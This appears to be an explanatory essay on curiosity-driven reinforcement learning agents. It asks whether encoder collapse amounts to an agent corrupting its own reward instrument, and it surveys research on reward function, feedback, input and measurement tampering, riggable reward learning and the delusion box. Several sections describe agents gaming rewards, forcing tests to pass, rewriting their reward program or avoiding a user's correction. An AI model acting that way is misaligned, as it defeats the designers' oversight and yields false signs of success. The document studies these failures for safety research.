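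A real agent meets none of the theorem's conditions exactly. In the proof, each state has its own row of features, but in a neural network a change made for one state affects many others. The proof also assumes that the predictor is linear and optimal at every moment. The theorem covers other measures of error, including absolute error and a version of cosine similarity, but only in the linear setting. In practice, designers rely on the predictor being near its optimum, which is plausible when it is a much smaller network than the encoder and can learn faster.

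The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, and this assumption may matter most for a curious agent. The algebra would still work with a changing policy, as long as the predictor were optimal for the data the policy currently produced. But curiosity rewards the policy for finding transitions that the predictor has not yet learned. When the policy finds such transitions, the predictor is no longer optimal, and the guarantee doesn't hold until it is optimal again.

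### A curious agent with a slowly moving target

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) builds a curious agent around this kind of protection, with no side task. The agent has two encoders. The first learns, and a recurrent network (which carries a memory from step to step) combines its features with past actions into a summary of what has happened so far. From this summary and the actions that follow, the agent predicts the features of later observations, up to 8 steps ahead in Atari games. The second encoder supplies the targets for these predictions and never trains on the prediction error. After each update, its weights become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the first encoder's weights, so half of any gap between the two remains after about 69 updates.

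The agent scales both the prediction and its target to length 1 before comparing them. Their squared distance then lies between 0 and 4 whatever the size of the features, so shrinking the features does not reduce it. However, scaling does not rule out constant features.

Guo and colleagues attribute the method's success to gradually improving targets. At first the second encoder is random, so the first one learns whatever helps to predict random features of the future. This knowledge slowly enters the second encoder, which then provides more informative targets. They offer this as an intuition, and it agrees with the direction Tang and colleagues derived for simple worlds.

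The researchers tested the agent on the ten hardest exploration games in the Atari collection and on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight three-dimensional tasks in which the agent must handle objects in the right order before it gets any reward. In both sets, the agent received the task's own reward as well as the curiosity reward. The table gives average scores over three runs, where 0 is random play and 100 is human level. Scores above 100 on a single task count as 100.

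| Agent | Ten Atari games | DM-HARD-8 |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.62 | 69.87 |
| BYOL-Explore with fixed random targets | 6.81 | 19.85 |
| Random network distillation | 78.32 | 14.36 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 57.43 | 12.42 |
| No curiosity reward | 63.38 | 7.10 |

Earlier agents needed human demonstrations to make significant progress on DM-HARD-8. A completely collapsed encoder could hardly have produced these results, but a partial collapse is still possible given the scores.

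In the experiment in the table's second row, Guo and colleagues never updated the second encoder, so the agent had to predict random features. Its average score on the Atari games dropped from 93.62 to 6.81. They conclude that learned targets are vital to the method, and the drop on DM-HARD-8 supports this.

The Atari figure probably makes random features look worse than they are. An agent with no curiosity reward scored 63.38, so fixed targets did more harm than a useless reward should. Random network distillation, which also uses a frozen random target, scored 78.32. With fixed targets, the prediction error still trained an encoder that the policy shares, so poor targets may have damaged the features the policy uses as well as its reward. On DM-HARD-8, the agent with fixed targets did better than the agent without curiosity.

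The slowly moving target requires memory for a second encoder, and the designer has to choose how fast it moves, although results on DM-HARD-8 changed little over a range of rates. The features still drift slowly. The method also does not deal with randomness. Guo and colleagues describe their test environments as fairly deterministic and leave highly random ones to future work.

### Requiring the features to vary

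The remaining approach adds a term to the loss that grows when the features become less varied. Curiosity research has used a simpler, related method for years. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues gave the encoder a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each feature to a standard spread across a batch of observations. They did this to keep the size of the reward consistent, but it also prevents the features at that layer from shrinking together. It does not stop two features from becoming copies of each other.

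VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun proposed for image recognition in 2021, deals with both problems. It penalizes any feature whose standard deviation across a batch falls below a set level, usually 1, and it penalizes correlations between different features. With these penalties, the error can train both sides of the comparison, so the method needs no stop-gradient.

In the two-state world, the prediction error of 0.36s² drives the feature's size s to zero. With a variance penalty of weight μ, the loss for s between 0 and 1 becomes

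0.36s² + μ(1 − s)

If μ is 1, the loss is lowest at s = 1 and the feature keeps its full size, but if μ is 0.36, the loss is lowest at s = 0.5 and the feature shrinks by half. The penalty is weighed against the prediction error, so it does not guarantee that the feature keeps its size. A designer has to make the penalty strong enough for the errors the agent will meet, including large ones, because a curious agent seeks them out.

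Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) goes further and prescribes the whole distribution of the features: an isotropic Gaussian, which is a bell curve with the same width in every direction. Training checks the features along many randomly chosen directions and penalises any departure from this shape. Constant features have no width in any direction, so they are penalised heavily. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this distribution is the best choice when nobody knows in advance what the features will be used for.

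Researchers have started to apply the idea to world models, which predict how an environment will develop. LeWorldModel, from 2026, trains its encoder and predictor together on the error in predicting the next features, plus a penalty that pushes the features towards a Gaussian. Researchers do not yet agree that the Gaussian is necessary, and another 2026 paper on world models is titled *No Gaussian Required*.

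A variance penalty also works well with the prediction error in one respect. If an encoder has room for only one of the three lamps, any of them can meet the required variance equally well, so the choice depends on the prediction error. Once the predictor has learned all it can, that error is lower for the lamp that always switches than for the coin-toss lamp, so training favours encoding the lamp that always switches.

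But features can vary and be predictable without being relevant, as with the wall textures in the VizDoom maze. A clock in the corner of the screen changes all the time and follows a simple rule, so it meets both requirements. Requiring a Gaussian distribution does not ensure relevance either, because a suitable formula can make any continuously varying quantity, such as the brightness of the nearest wall, exactly Gaussian. Tang and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, because ΦᵀΦ records how much the features vary and overlap but not what they represent.

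Judging by the DM-HARD-8 results, the choice of features can determine what an agent explores. On Navigate Cubes, which mainly requires moving around, both random network distillation and BYOL-Explore with fixed targets reached the maximum score of 10. On Baseball, which requires using objects, each scored 0.01, while the full BYOL-Explore agent scored 9.94. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features leads an agent to explore space, whereas most of the other tasks require it to experiment with objects and tools. The random targets could not collapse in either task, because the networks that produced them were never trained.

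## What counts as tampering with a reward or a measurement?

Collapse corrupts the instrument through the gradient route, in which training updates change the encoder's parameters because doing so lowers the error. An agent that acts in the world also has an action route, in which its actions change the instrument itself, the instrument's inputs, or its training data. Research on reward tampering mostly concerns the action route, and its definitions are narrower than everyday words like "cheating". A student can get an undeserved grade by memorising old exam papers or by altering the mark sheet, but only altering the mark sheet interferes with the marking.

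### Observed and intended reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the observed reward, the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. For a curiosity reward, the observed reward is the reading, and the intended reward would follow the intended quantity. A reward process produces the observed reward. It typically includes an implemented reward function (usually a program on a nearby computer), sensors that supply the function's input, and sometimes a way for a user to update the program.

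Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. In one version, the reward program has two adjustable parameters:

Rₜ = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program initially rewards rocks instead. A user stands on one square of the grid and sets both parameters to their intended values if the agent comes by. Two other squares each represent one of the parameters, and stepping on either square flips the sign of its parameter.

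An agent that maximises observed reward does best by setting both parameters to +1 and then pushing everything into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it observes a reward of 2 at every step, but the intended reward is 0.

Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. Designers rely on conditions under which the implemented reward function matches the intended one, or eventually will. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by violating one of these conditions. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not step on the parameter squares and does not walk around the user.

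An agent that walks around the user prevents a correction without touching the program, so the program goes on rewarding rocks. This is feedback tampering, which means influencing how the reward function is trained or updated. Everitt and colleagues count it as a form of reward function tampering. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, with a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

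The agent can also falsify the reward program's input without changing the program. In a third version of the grid, the agent and the reward program receive a view of only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. If it fills all four visible squares with fakes and then goes to the goal area, it gets the highest possible observed reward without moving any diamonds.

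Input tampering occurs when an agent changes the relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter for the task, beyond the range the designers intended. The designers have to allow some change, because the relationship also changes when the agent turns its head. The definition refers to features that matter for the task because holding a picture in front of a camera doesn't change the camera's relationship to the world as a whole. The camera still records whatever is in front of it, but the image no longer indicates the number of diamonds, which is what matters here.

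In plain gaming, by contrast, the agent gets unintended reward from a process that it has left intact. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, mention a robot meant to explore that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon discovers that driving in circles is an optimal strategy. Its sensors work and the program calculates the reward correctly, but the designers chose a poor description of exploring. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases from reward tampering, although they admit an overlap, since input tampering is a kind of gaming in which the agent gets unintended reward through false input to the reward function.

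These classifications depend on how someone describes the system. In the usual mathematical description, in terms of states, actions and rewards, stepping on a parameter square is a move like any other. It counts as tampering only because the designers regard that square as part of the reward program and rely on the agent to stay off it.

### When tampering pays

Whether an agent has any reason to tamper is a separate question. Everitt and colleagues analyse it with causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds rewards, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

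In the grid with adjustable parameters, the agent's first action, A₁, can affect the next state of the world, S₂, which includes the positions of the rocks and diamonds. It can also affect the parameters the program will use at the next step, Θ₂. Both influence the next reward, R₂, so the diagram contains two paths from the action to the reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, by moving objects
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, by changing how the program scores them

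The designers want the agent to earn its reward by moving objects, because the user benefits from where the diamonds are and rarely from the parameter values.

An instrumental goal is an event the agent has reason to bring about as a means of getting reward. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent be able to cause the event and that the event increase the observed reward. Influencing a node cannot be an instrumental goal if no path from a decision to a reward passes through that node.

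The diagrams can rule out a reason to tamper, but a path does not prove that there is one, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible. If the program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the path through Θ₂ would still be in the diagram, but the agent would gain nothing by using it.

Neither condition refers to what the agent understands. Everitt and colleagues expect these goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, but they leave open whether this requires advanced causal reasoning. In such a small grid, an agent could presumably find the parameter squares by trial and error, without representing what they do.

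The conditions for an instrumental goal are also separate from the definition of tampering. An agent that accidentally knocks its camera out of place may have tampered with its input, even if its reward falls as a result.

### Several measurements and the appearance of success

Designers of complex systems often cannot observe the outcome they want and have to rely on several indirect measurements. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, define measurement tampering as an AI system subverting multiple such measurements so that the outcome appears good although the system has not achieved it. They give the example of a model that is rewarded when the code it writes passes a set of tests. Instead of completing the task, the model might interfere with the tests and force them to pass.

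One of their datasets consists of short programs about a vault that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each act, and then three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description of itself includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites two of the vault's functions so that the shine is always 5 and the description always lists a diamond. The robber then takes the real diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the measurements are the same but the diamond is still in the vault.

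Reward tampering requires corrupting only a single number, whereas measurement tampering requires the agent to deal with several measurements. If the protector had not added the hard rock, the hardness measurement would have revealed the theft.

Measurement tampering also has to make the outcome look successful. Reward function tampering does not, because it occurs whenever an agent influences the reward function by breaking one of the designers' conditions, whether the observed reward then rises or falls. This difference matters for encoder collapse, which drives the reading towards zero.

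The two groups also distinguish tampering from gaming differently. Roger and colleagues describe measurement tampering as a type of specification gaming, their term for behaviour that looks good on an imperfect proxy but is not what the designers wanted. In the vault, rewriting the functions changes the instrument, but the rock leaves it unchanged, because the hardness measurement correctly finds a hard object. Under Everitt and colleagues' definitions, the rock is probably input tampering, like a picture in front of a camera, because it breaks the connection between hardness and the presence of a diamond.

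There is a clearer disagreement over an example in another dataset, where a function that is supposed to add two numbers returns twice the first one. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, because neither uses two different numbers. Nobody has altered the tests, so Everitt and colleagues would call this gaming, but Roger and colleagues include it as a fake positive. However, Roger and colleagues claim only that their datasets share some similarities with measurement tampering, so the example is better taken as an imperfect example of tampering than as a rival definition.

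### Agents that influence what they learn to want

In the grid with a user, the agent's route determines which reward function it ends up with. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study the general problem of agents that are still learning their reward function while acting to maximise it.

Their main example is a child who wants career advice. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer, "banker" or "doctor", as its reward function. The banker's reward function pays 10 and the doctor's pays 1, because being a banker is assumed to be the easier way to earn reward. The character of this learning process depends on what the child already believes about the parents:

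| What the child believes | After asking the mother | After asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

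A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with. The child who already knows both answers asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. The child learns nothing by asking and in effect picks its own reward function. Armstrong and colleagues liken riggability to an incentive for feedback tampering.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If the parents agree, there is such a fact, and the agent can learn it from either parent.

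When the parents' answers are separate coin tosses with the same odds, the child cannot make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the tosses may come out so that the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child's reward function then depends on whom it asks, and no fact about the world determines which one is correct.

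An agent's influence over its reward can do harm even when it doesn't shift the reward in any direction on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, which makes the process unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

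A riggable process can even lead an agent to give up reward. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child who knows the answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. In a gridworld version, an agent can walk to a pile of money, which gives a banker a reward of 10, or to a stethoscope, which gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each step takes away 0.1. When both parents are certain to say doctor, the agent learns not to ask. Until it asks, its reward function is half banker and half doctor, so it earns 4.9 by going straight to the money. Under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have given it, going straight to the money earns −0.1. This agent avoids its parents for much the same reason that the other agent walks around the user.

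Riggability is hard to apply to curiosity. A curious agent constantly changes what it will find rewarding, because every visit to a corridor makes the corridor less surprising. Taken literally, this makes its reward riggable, but designers want the reward to change in this way. Curiosity can also be described as a single fixed function of everything the agent has done and seen, which leaves no reward function to learn and so nothing to rig. Armstrong and colleagues note that any learning process can be described by such a function, and that one cannot tell from the function whether the original process was riggable. As with the parameter squares, someone first has to specify which part of the system is the instrument.

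### A television in the maze

The noisy-television problem began as a thought experiment about agents that seek what they cannot predict. A television showing random channels should attract such an agent and keep it watching indefinitely. Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in their games, so they built their maze with the switchable television to test it.

Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without curiosity never found it. Adding the television made the curious agents learn far more slowly, but it did not always distract them permanently.

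The television keeps producing reward because even a perfect model cannot predict it. When the reward is surprisal, the average reward under a perfect model equals the entropy of the transition, which is the uncertainty that remains when the probabilities are known exactly. If the television has eight equally likely channels, each switch gives an average reward of ln 8, or about 2.08. A step with only one possible outcome gives a reward of 0 once the agent has learned it.

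The agent causes each of these surprises itself, but it is gaming the reward rather than tampering with the instrument. The picture on the screen changes, and the agent's view shows the change correctly. The encoder turns that view into features in the usual way, and the predictor gets those features wrong. The instrument therefore measures prediction error accurately, but prediction error is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from a random channel. The designers introduced that weakness when they chose the reward, and the agent exploits it without altering the instrument.

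An agent that watches television influences its instrument by filling the predictor's training data with television, but this influence is part of the design because a curious agent is meant to choose its own data. If the designers had relied on the agent to collect varied data from the whole maze, an agent that spent all its time at the screen would break that condition, and one could call this feedback tampering.

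Theoretical work on idealised agents supports the view that the fault lies in the choice of reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations that are hard to predict, while an information-seeking agent looks for ones that will change its beliefs about which environment it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a gridworld with a source of random noise next to the starting position. Two entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch the noise constantly. The information-seeking agent explores normally, because noise does not change its beliefs.

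### The delusion box

In Ring and Orseau's thought experiment, a device called the delusion box sits between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes first passes through the box, which runs a program that the agent writes. At first the program passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs anything, including misleading observations.

Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box:

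- **A reward-seeking agent** would use it. The reward is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- **A goal-seeking agent** would use it too. Its goal is defined in terms of observations, so it can send itself the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal.
- **A prediction-seeking agent**, which gets utility for each correct prediction, would replace the world with a sequence that is easy to predict.
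- **A knowledge-seeking agent** would not use it consistently. This agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and the output of its own program fits every environment that contains such a box. To learn which of them it is in, it has to let real observations through.

Ring and Orseau also work out when the reward-seeking agent will start using the box. If it expects an average reward of r̄ per step without the box, it will start at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If that average is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. These agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau argue mostly informally rather than with proofs.

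Everitt and colleagues classify the delusion box as input tampering. The program that computes the reward still works, but its input no longer depends on the world as the designers intended. They add that an agent has less reason to tamper with the input when it relies on the same observations as the reward function, because false input would also leave it less information for choosing actions.

Unlike the prediction-seeking agent, a curious agent would not fill its view with an easy sequence, because the sequence would soon give it no more reward. In this respect it is closer to the knowledge-seeking agent, but it could still end up using the box.

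Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its inputs, and it considers only environments that are deterministic programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are equivalent in deterministic environments, but that noise distracts an entropy-seeking agent in random ones. An agent that leaves the delusion box alone could therefore still get stuck watching a noisy television.

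An ideal agent can also predict its own program's output, but a real predictor has limited capacity. A curious agent could program the box to produce pseudo-random static and earn a high reward indefinitely, because the static follows a fixed rule that is too complicated for the predictor to learn.

This static could look exactly like a television tuned to static to the encoder and the predictor. But the television is part of the maze, while the box cuts the instrument off from the maze. The two cases can be very similar. If the agent walks up to the television until the screen fills its view, the screen hides the rest of the maze just as the box would. Even this is gaming, because the agent got there by moving around, which is a kind of variation the designers surely intended.

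### A covered camera and an edited program

Suppose a cleaning robot loses a point for every piece of dirt its camera sees, and it covers the lens with a cloth. The reward program is unchanged, but its input no longer depends on the dirt. This is input tampering. Covering the lens meets both conditions for an instrumental goal because the robot can do it and it raises the reward. If a second sensor still detects the dirt, however, this is not yet measurement tampering, which requires the appearance of success.

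The robot could get the same reward by facing a clean wall all day. Turning around is normally allowed, so whether this counts as tampering depends on what range the designers intended, and they may never have thought about it.

Covering the lens has the opposite effect on a curious agent's reward. Every view is black, so the predictor soon learns to predict it and the reward falls to zero. The agent can cover its lens, but it has no instrumental reason to, because its reward would rise only briefly, while the black view was new. If it covered the lens by accident, its input would be as corrupted as the cleaning robot's.

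Editing the reward program is the clearest case of reward function tampering. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score, regardless of how well it played.

In a curious agent, the equivalent program includes the reward's scale, the predictor and the encoder. If the agent could edit the scale η to be a thousand times larger, every curiosity reward would grow by the same factor while the prediction errors stayed the same.

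The agent could also damage the predictor so that it never learned anything. The reward would stay high everywhere and would still accurately measure prediction error, as it does with the television. This would still be tampering, because the designers relied on the predictor improving with experience. An accurate measure of prediction error is therefore not enough to show that the instrument is intact.

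Editing the encoder to give every observation the same features would also be reward function tampering. But the curiosity reward would fall to zero once the predictor had adjusted, so training a policy to maximise that reward would not encourage the edit.

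## Is encoder collapse a case of an agent corrupting its own instrument?

Training a policy for curiosity reward would not favour a collapsed encoder, yet training the encoder itself can produce one if nothing protects it. Calling that corruption rests on four premises:

1. The reward is the reading of an adjustable instrument.
2. A process inside the system adjusts that instrument.
3. The process makes the adjustment because it improves a score computed from the reading.
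4. The adjustment breaks the link between the reading and the intended quantity.

If all four hold, the system has corrupted the instrument that scores it. No published work seems to make the argument in this form, although its parts come from existing research on curiosity and reward tampering.

### Testing the premises

The first premise, that the instrument can change, holds whenever the encoder trains. Everitt and colleagues model reward tampering with a reward program whose parameters can change from one step to the next. In a curious agent, the corresponding parameters are the weights of the encoder and the predictor. Designers want some of these weights to change, since the reward for a familiar place should fall as the predictor learns. Changes to the instrument are therefore normal, and only some do harm.

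The second premise depends on what counts as the system. Pathak and colleagues describe their agent as two subsystems, a "reward generator" and a policy, so by their account the instrument is part of the agent. But the policy doesn't adjust the instrument. If one recorded a million transitions, switched the policy off and trained an unprotected encoder on the recording, the encoder would still collapse. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, by contrast, the parameters change only when the agent walks onto the parameters' squares or the user's.

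Comparing two ways that features might shrink helps to assess the third premise. Weight decay, a common training technique, pulls every weight towards zero at each update, so it can shrink the features whatever the prediction error is. Training on the error calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. If the features shrink this way, they do so because shrinking improves the score. Training has then selected for shrinking in a quite literal sense, which distinguishes collapse from the clouding of a camera lens with age.

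The fourth premise is true of only some collapses. In the earlier example of three lamps, one always switches, one switches nine times in ten and one follows a coin toss. Once the predictor has learned all it can, its errors on them are 0, 0.36 and 1. The total is 1.36, but the ideal reading would be 0 because nothing remains to be learned. If the encoder now trains to lower the error until the coin-toss feature has shrunk to a tenth of its size, the total falls to about 0.08, so the reading becomes more accurate even though the encoder has lost information.

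When the predictor is untrained, it may not yet have learned the rule for the lamp that always switches, and the same training can erase that lamp from the encoding before it does. The reading then falls even though there was still something to learn, and the premise holds. A fall in the reading is therefore not enough to show corruption, because it also matters whether the lost information was still worth learning.

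### A change that costs the policy its reward

Encoder collapse leaves the reward-seeking part of the system with less reward, which makes "tampering" an odd word for it. Worries about reward tampering are usually about agents that get too much reward. Everitt and colleagues, for example, recall experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

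However, the policy is trained to raise the prediction error and the predictor to lower it, and the designer decides which of the two the encoder is trained to do. The table compares three possible designs for the two-state world after the same amount of training, assuming that the predictor always keeps up with the encoder.

| Effect of the encoder's training on the error | Feature in A and B | Average squared error | Policy's reward |
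|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.0036 | A hundredth of what it was |
| None | 1 and −1 | 0.36 | Unchanged |
| Raises it | 10 and −10 | 36 | A hundred times what it was |

The world and the policy's behaviour are the same in all three rows. Nothing is left to learn in any of them, so a reading of 36 is further from the intended quantity than a reading of 0.36.

Only the third design resembles the rats. It would seriously hurt the agent's performance in a game, because the policy trains on the sum of the curiosity reward and the game's own reward. If the curiosity reward were 36 per step in the VizDoom maze, the +1 for reaching the vest would hardly count. Reaching the vest would also end the episode, so the agent would stop receiving curiosity reward.

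Inflation also enlarges noisy features the most. Among the three lamps, the coin-toss feature grows fastest because its error is largest. By the time it is ten times its original size, the second lamp's feature has grown by a factor of only 2.3 and the first lamp's has not grown at all. The coin toss then accounts for 98% of the total error, up from 74%. An encoder trained, like the policy, to increase prediction error would in effect build a noisy television into the features.

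Shrinking and inflation come from the same mechanism with opposite signs. The objection is therefore right about who benefits, but it doesn't show that the instrument is sound. For example, a school might write its own exams and want few mistakes, while an inspector earns a fee for each mistake found. If the school sets a single question that everybody can answer, its results are perfect and the inspector earns nothing. The exam is worthless even though the inspector hasn't tampered with it.

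### Equation 7 of the 2017 paper

The paper on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module puts both sides of this conflict into one minimisation, its equation 7:

min over θ_P, θ_I, θ_F of [ −λ E[Σₜ rₜ] + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F ]

Here θ_P stands for the policy's parameters, θ_F for the predictor's, and θ_I for those of the network that recovers the action, including its encoder. L_I is that network's loss, and L_F is half the squared prediction error. The constant λ weights the policy's total reward, which has a minus sign because the policy maximises it, and β, set to 0.2, weights the prediction error.

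Since the curiosity part of the reward is ηL_F, the prediction error enters the expression with both signs. For a single transition, the two terms add up to

−ληL_F + βL_F = (β − λη) L_F

Suppose first that every parameter trains to lower the whole expression. If λη is 0.1, the error's coefficient is 0.1, so training the encoder lowers the error. If λη is 0.3, the coefficient is −0.1, so training the encoder raises the error. But the predictor would then also train to raise the error and learn to predict badly, which cannot be what anyone intended.

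Pathak and colleagues call the expression a composition of three earlier equations, each of which is optimised over only one set of parameters. The policy maximises reward, the network that recovers the action minimises L_I, and the predictor minimises L_F. If training kept to this division, the prediction error would not be used to train the encoder. However, the paper also describes optimising the two losses jointly, which suggests that the encoder is trained to lower the prediction error as well. The expression is therefore compatible with all three designs in the table, and the derivatives a programmer computes determine which one is implemented.

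The way policies train removes one of the three in practice. Pathak and colleagues used a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The method uses the reward only as a number and does not compute how it would change if the encoder's weights changed. The encoder therefore receives no gradient from the policy's objective, which rewards prediction error.

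### Which gradients reach the encoder in code

Li, a user of the code released with the paper, used a small test network to check how the software assigns weights, and noticed that the policy and the curiosity module have encoders with the same structure but different weights. On this reading, the module trains without any gradient from the policy, and its prediction error reaches the policy only as reward.

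In at least one implementation, the prediction error trains the module's own encoder. Paula, in *RL with Curiosity Rewards for DM*, adapted the method for a spoken dialogue system, using a file that carries Pathak's 2017 copyright notice. One function returns the prediction error to the policy as a plain number. Another trains the module on a weighted sum of the loss for recovering the action (0.8) and the prediction error (0.2). Nothing in the file stops the gradient at the features, so it reaches the encoder through both the predictor's input and its target.

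According to a comment in the file, the predictor's training treats the action as fixed so that it cannot reduce the error by changing what the policy did, but the target has no such protection. A disabled line would train the module on the prediction error alone, with the note "when no feature encoding is used!" That restriction is sensible because, without an encoder, the target is the dialogue system's raw state, which training cannot simplify.

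In this version the side task probably outweighs the pressure to collapse. Paula replaced squared distance with a cosine loss, which lies between 0 and 2, so even a complete collapse could save at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The system has 16 actions. If it used them equally often and good features identified them perfectly, a collapse would raise the side task's loss by ln 16, or about 2.77, at a weighted cost of 2.2. (An adaptation that changes the loss may also differ from the original in other ways, so this is evidence about the design and not proof of what the 2017 agents did.)

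Guo and colleagues built their own version of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module to compare with BYOL-Explore. They trained its encoder only to recover the agent's action and put a stop-gradient on the prediction target. The two versions therefore differ on the third premise, because only the original trains its encoder partly to lower the prediction error.

### An encoder shared with the policy

The shared version of BYOL-Explore removes the separation that Li found. The policy and the world model use the same encoder and recurrent network, and both losses train these shared parts. The policy is trained to raise the instrument's reading, so its loss now updates weights that are part of the instrument. For the Atari games, Guo and colleagues multiplied the prediction loss by 5 before adding it to the policy's loss.

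Sharing an encoder lets the policy's training affect the prediction error that serves as its reward, but the policy's loss contains no derivative of that reward. Training changes the shared features in whatever way makes rewarding actions more likely, and a larger prediction error does not by itself make the policy better at choosing actions. Training could still raise the error by accident, because every change to the shared encoder slowly enters the second encoder, which supplies the targets, and the predictor then has to catch up. In that case the second premise would hold, because the policy's training would disturb the instrument, but the third would fail, because the disturbance would not be selected for its effect on the reading.

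There is also little to gain from changing the size of the features, because the design scales predictions and targets to length 1. It divides the curiosity rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so doubling every reward would make no lasting difference to the policy.

The results show no sign that sharing an encoder ruins the instrument. On the ten Atari games, the agent with a shared encoder averaged a capped score of 93.62, compared with 80.83 for the agent with separate networks. Most of the gap comes from one game, Pitfall, where the shared encoder averaged about 25,176 and the separate networks averaged 0. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on DM-HARD-8 because separate networks need twice the memory. Game scores also don't measure whether the features lost anything, and a shared encoder may help the policy while serving the reward less well.

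### Corruption without a goal

Even where the first three premises hold, one may object that gradient descent has no goals. It follows a slope, without a model of the instrument or any representation of what the reading measures. On this view, saying that the system corrupts its instrument attributes agency to a process that has none.

Everitt and colleagues do not require understanding, and they remark, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that "competence often precedes comprehension". Encoder training is a good example, because in the two-state world it finds the easiest way to reduce the loss, without representing the loss, the features or the world as such.

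The conditions for an instrumental goal are harder to meet. Training can cause a collapse, but the observed reward would also have to rise, and instead it falls. Collapse meets this second condition only if we treat the encoder and its training as a separate agent whose reward is the negative of the prediction error.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A river is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change course just because a different course had become more useful. We can put the encoder to a similar test by treating its features as the actions and changing how they affect the score. The result of training changes accordingly. In the two-state world, training shrinks the feature with the plain prediction error, keeps it at full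 size with a strong enough penalty on features that vary too little, and inflates it if a high error improves the score.

So the encoder passes the test only if we include its training, because once the weights are frozen, changing the scoring rule doesn't change the encoder's output. The test is also easy to pass. An ordinary image classifier would pass if we included its training, since it would learn different labels under a different loss. Passing therefore gives us a reason to say that the corruption happens for the sake of the score, but no reason to suppose foresight or intent.

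The curious agent contains at least two adaptive parts, the encoder and the policy, so the phrase "its own instrument" is ambiguous. Prediction error scores both, but the encoder is trained to lower it and the policy is trained to raise it. When the encoder's training corrupts this measure, only the encoder's score improves.

### The policy's influence through training data

The policy can affect the encoder in one way, by choosing the experience on which the encoder trains. Suppose an agent can visit two rooms, one with the coin-toss lamp and one with the lamp that switches nine times in ten. If it spends equal time in both, an encoder that lowers the error shrinks the coin-toss feature 2.8 times as fast as the other. But a curious agent prefers the coin-toss room, where the error is larger. If it spends 90% of its time there, the coin-toss feature shrinks 25 times as fast as the other,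 so the policy speeds up the loss of the feature that earns it reward.

An encoder trained to recover the agent's action can respond in the opposite way. In the maze with the switchable television, the picture helps the encoder recover the action only because the agent changes the channel. The agent's behaviour thus supplies data that keep the noisy picture in the features, which keeps the reward high.

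This second case looks much more like tampering than collapse does, since the policy's action changes the instrument in a way that increases the policy's reward. But training may never have favoured the action for that reason. Changing the channel already brings an immediate reward because the new picture is surprising, so the change to the encoder could be a side effect that happens to help the policy.

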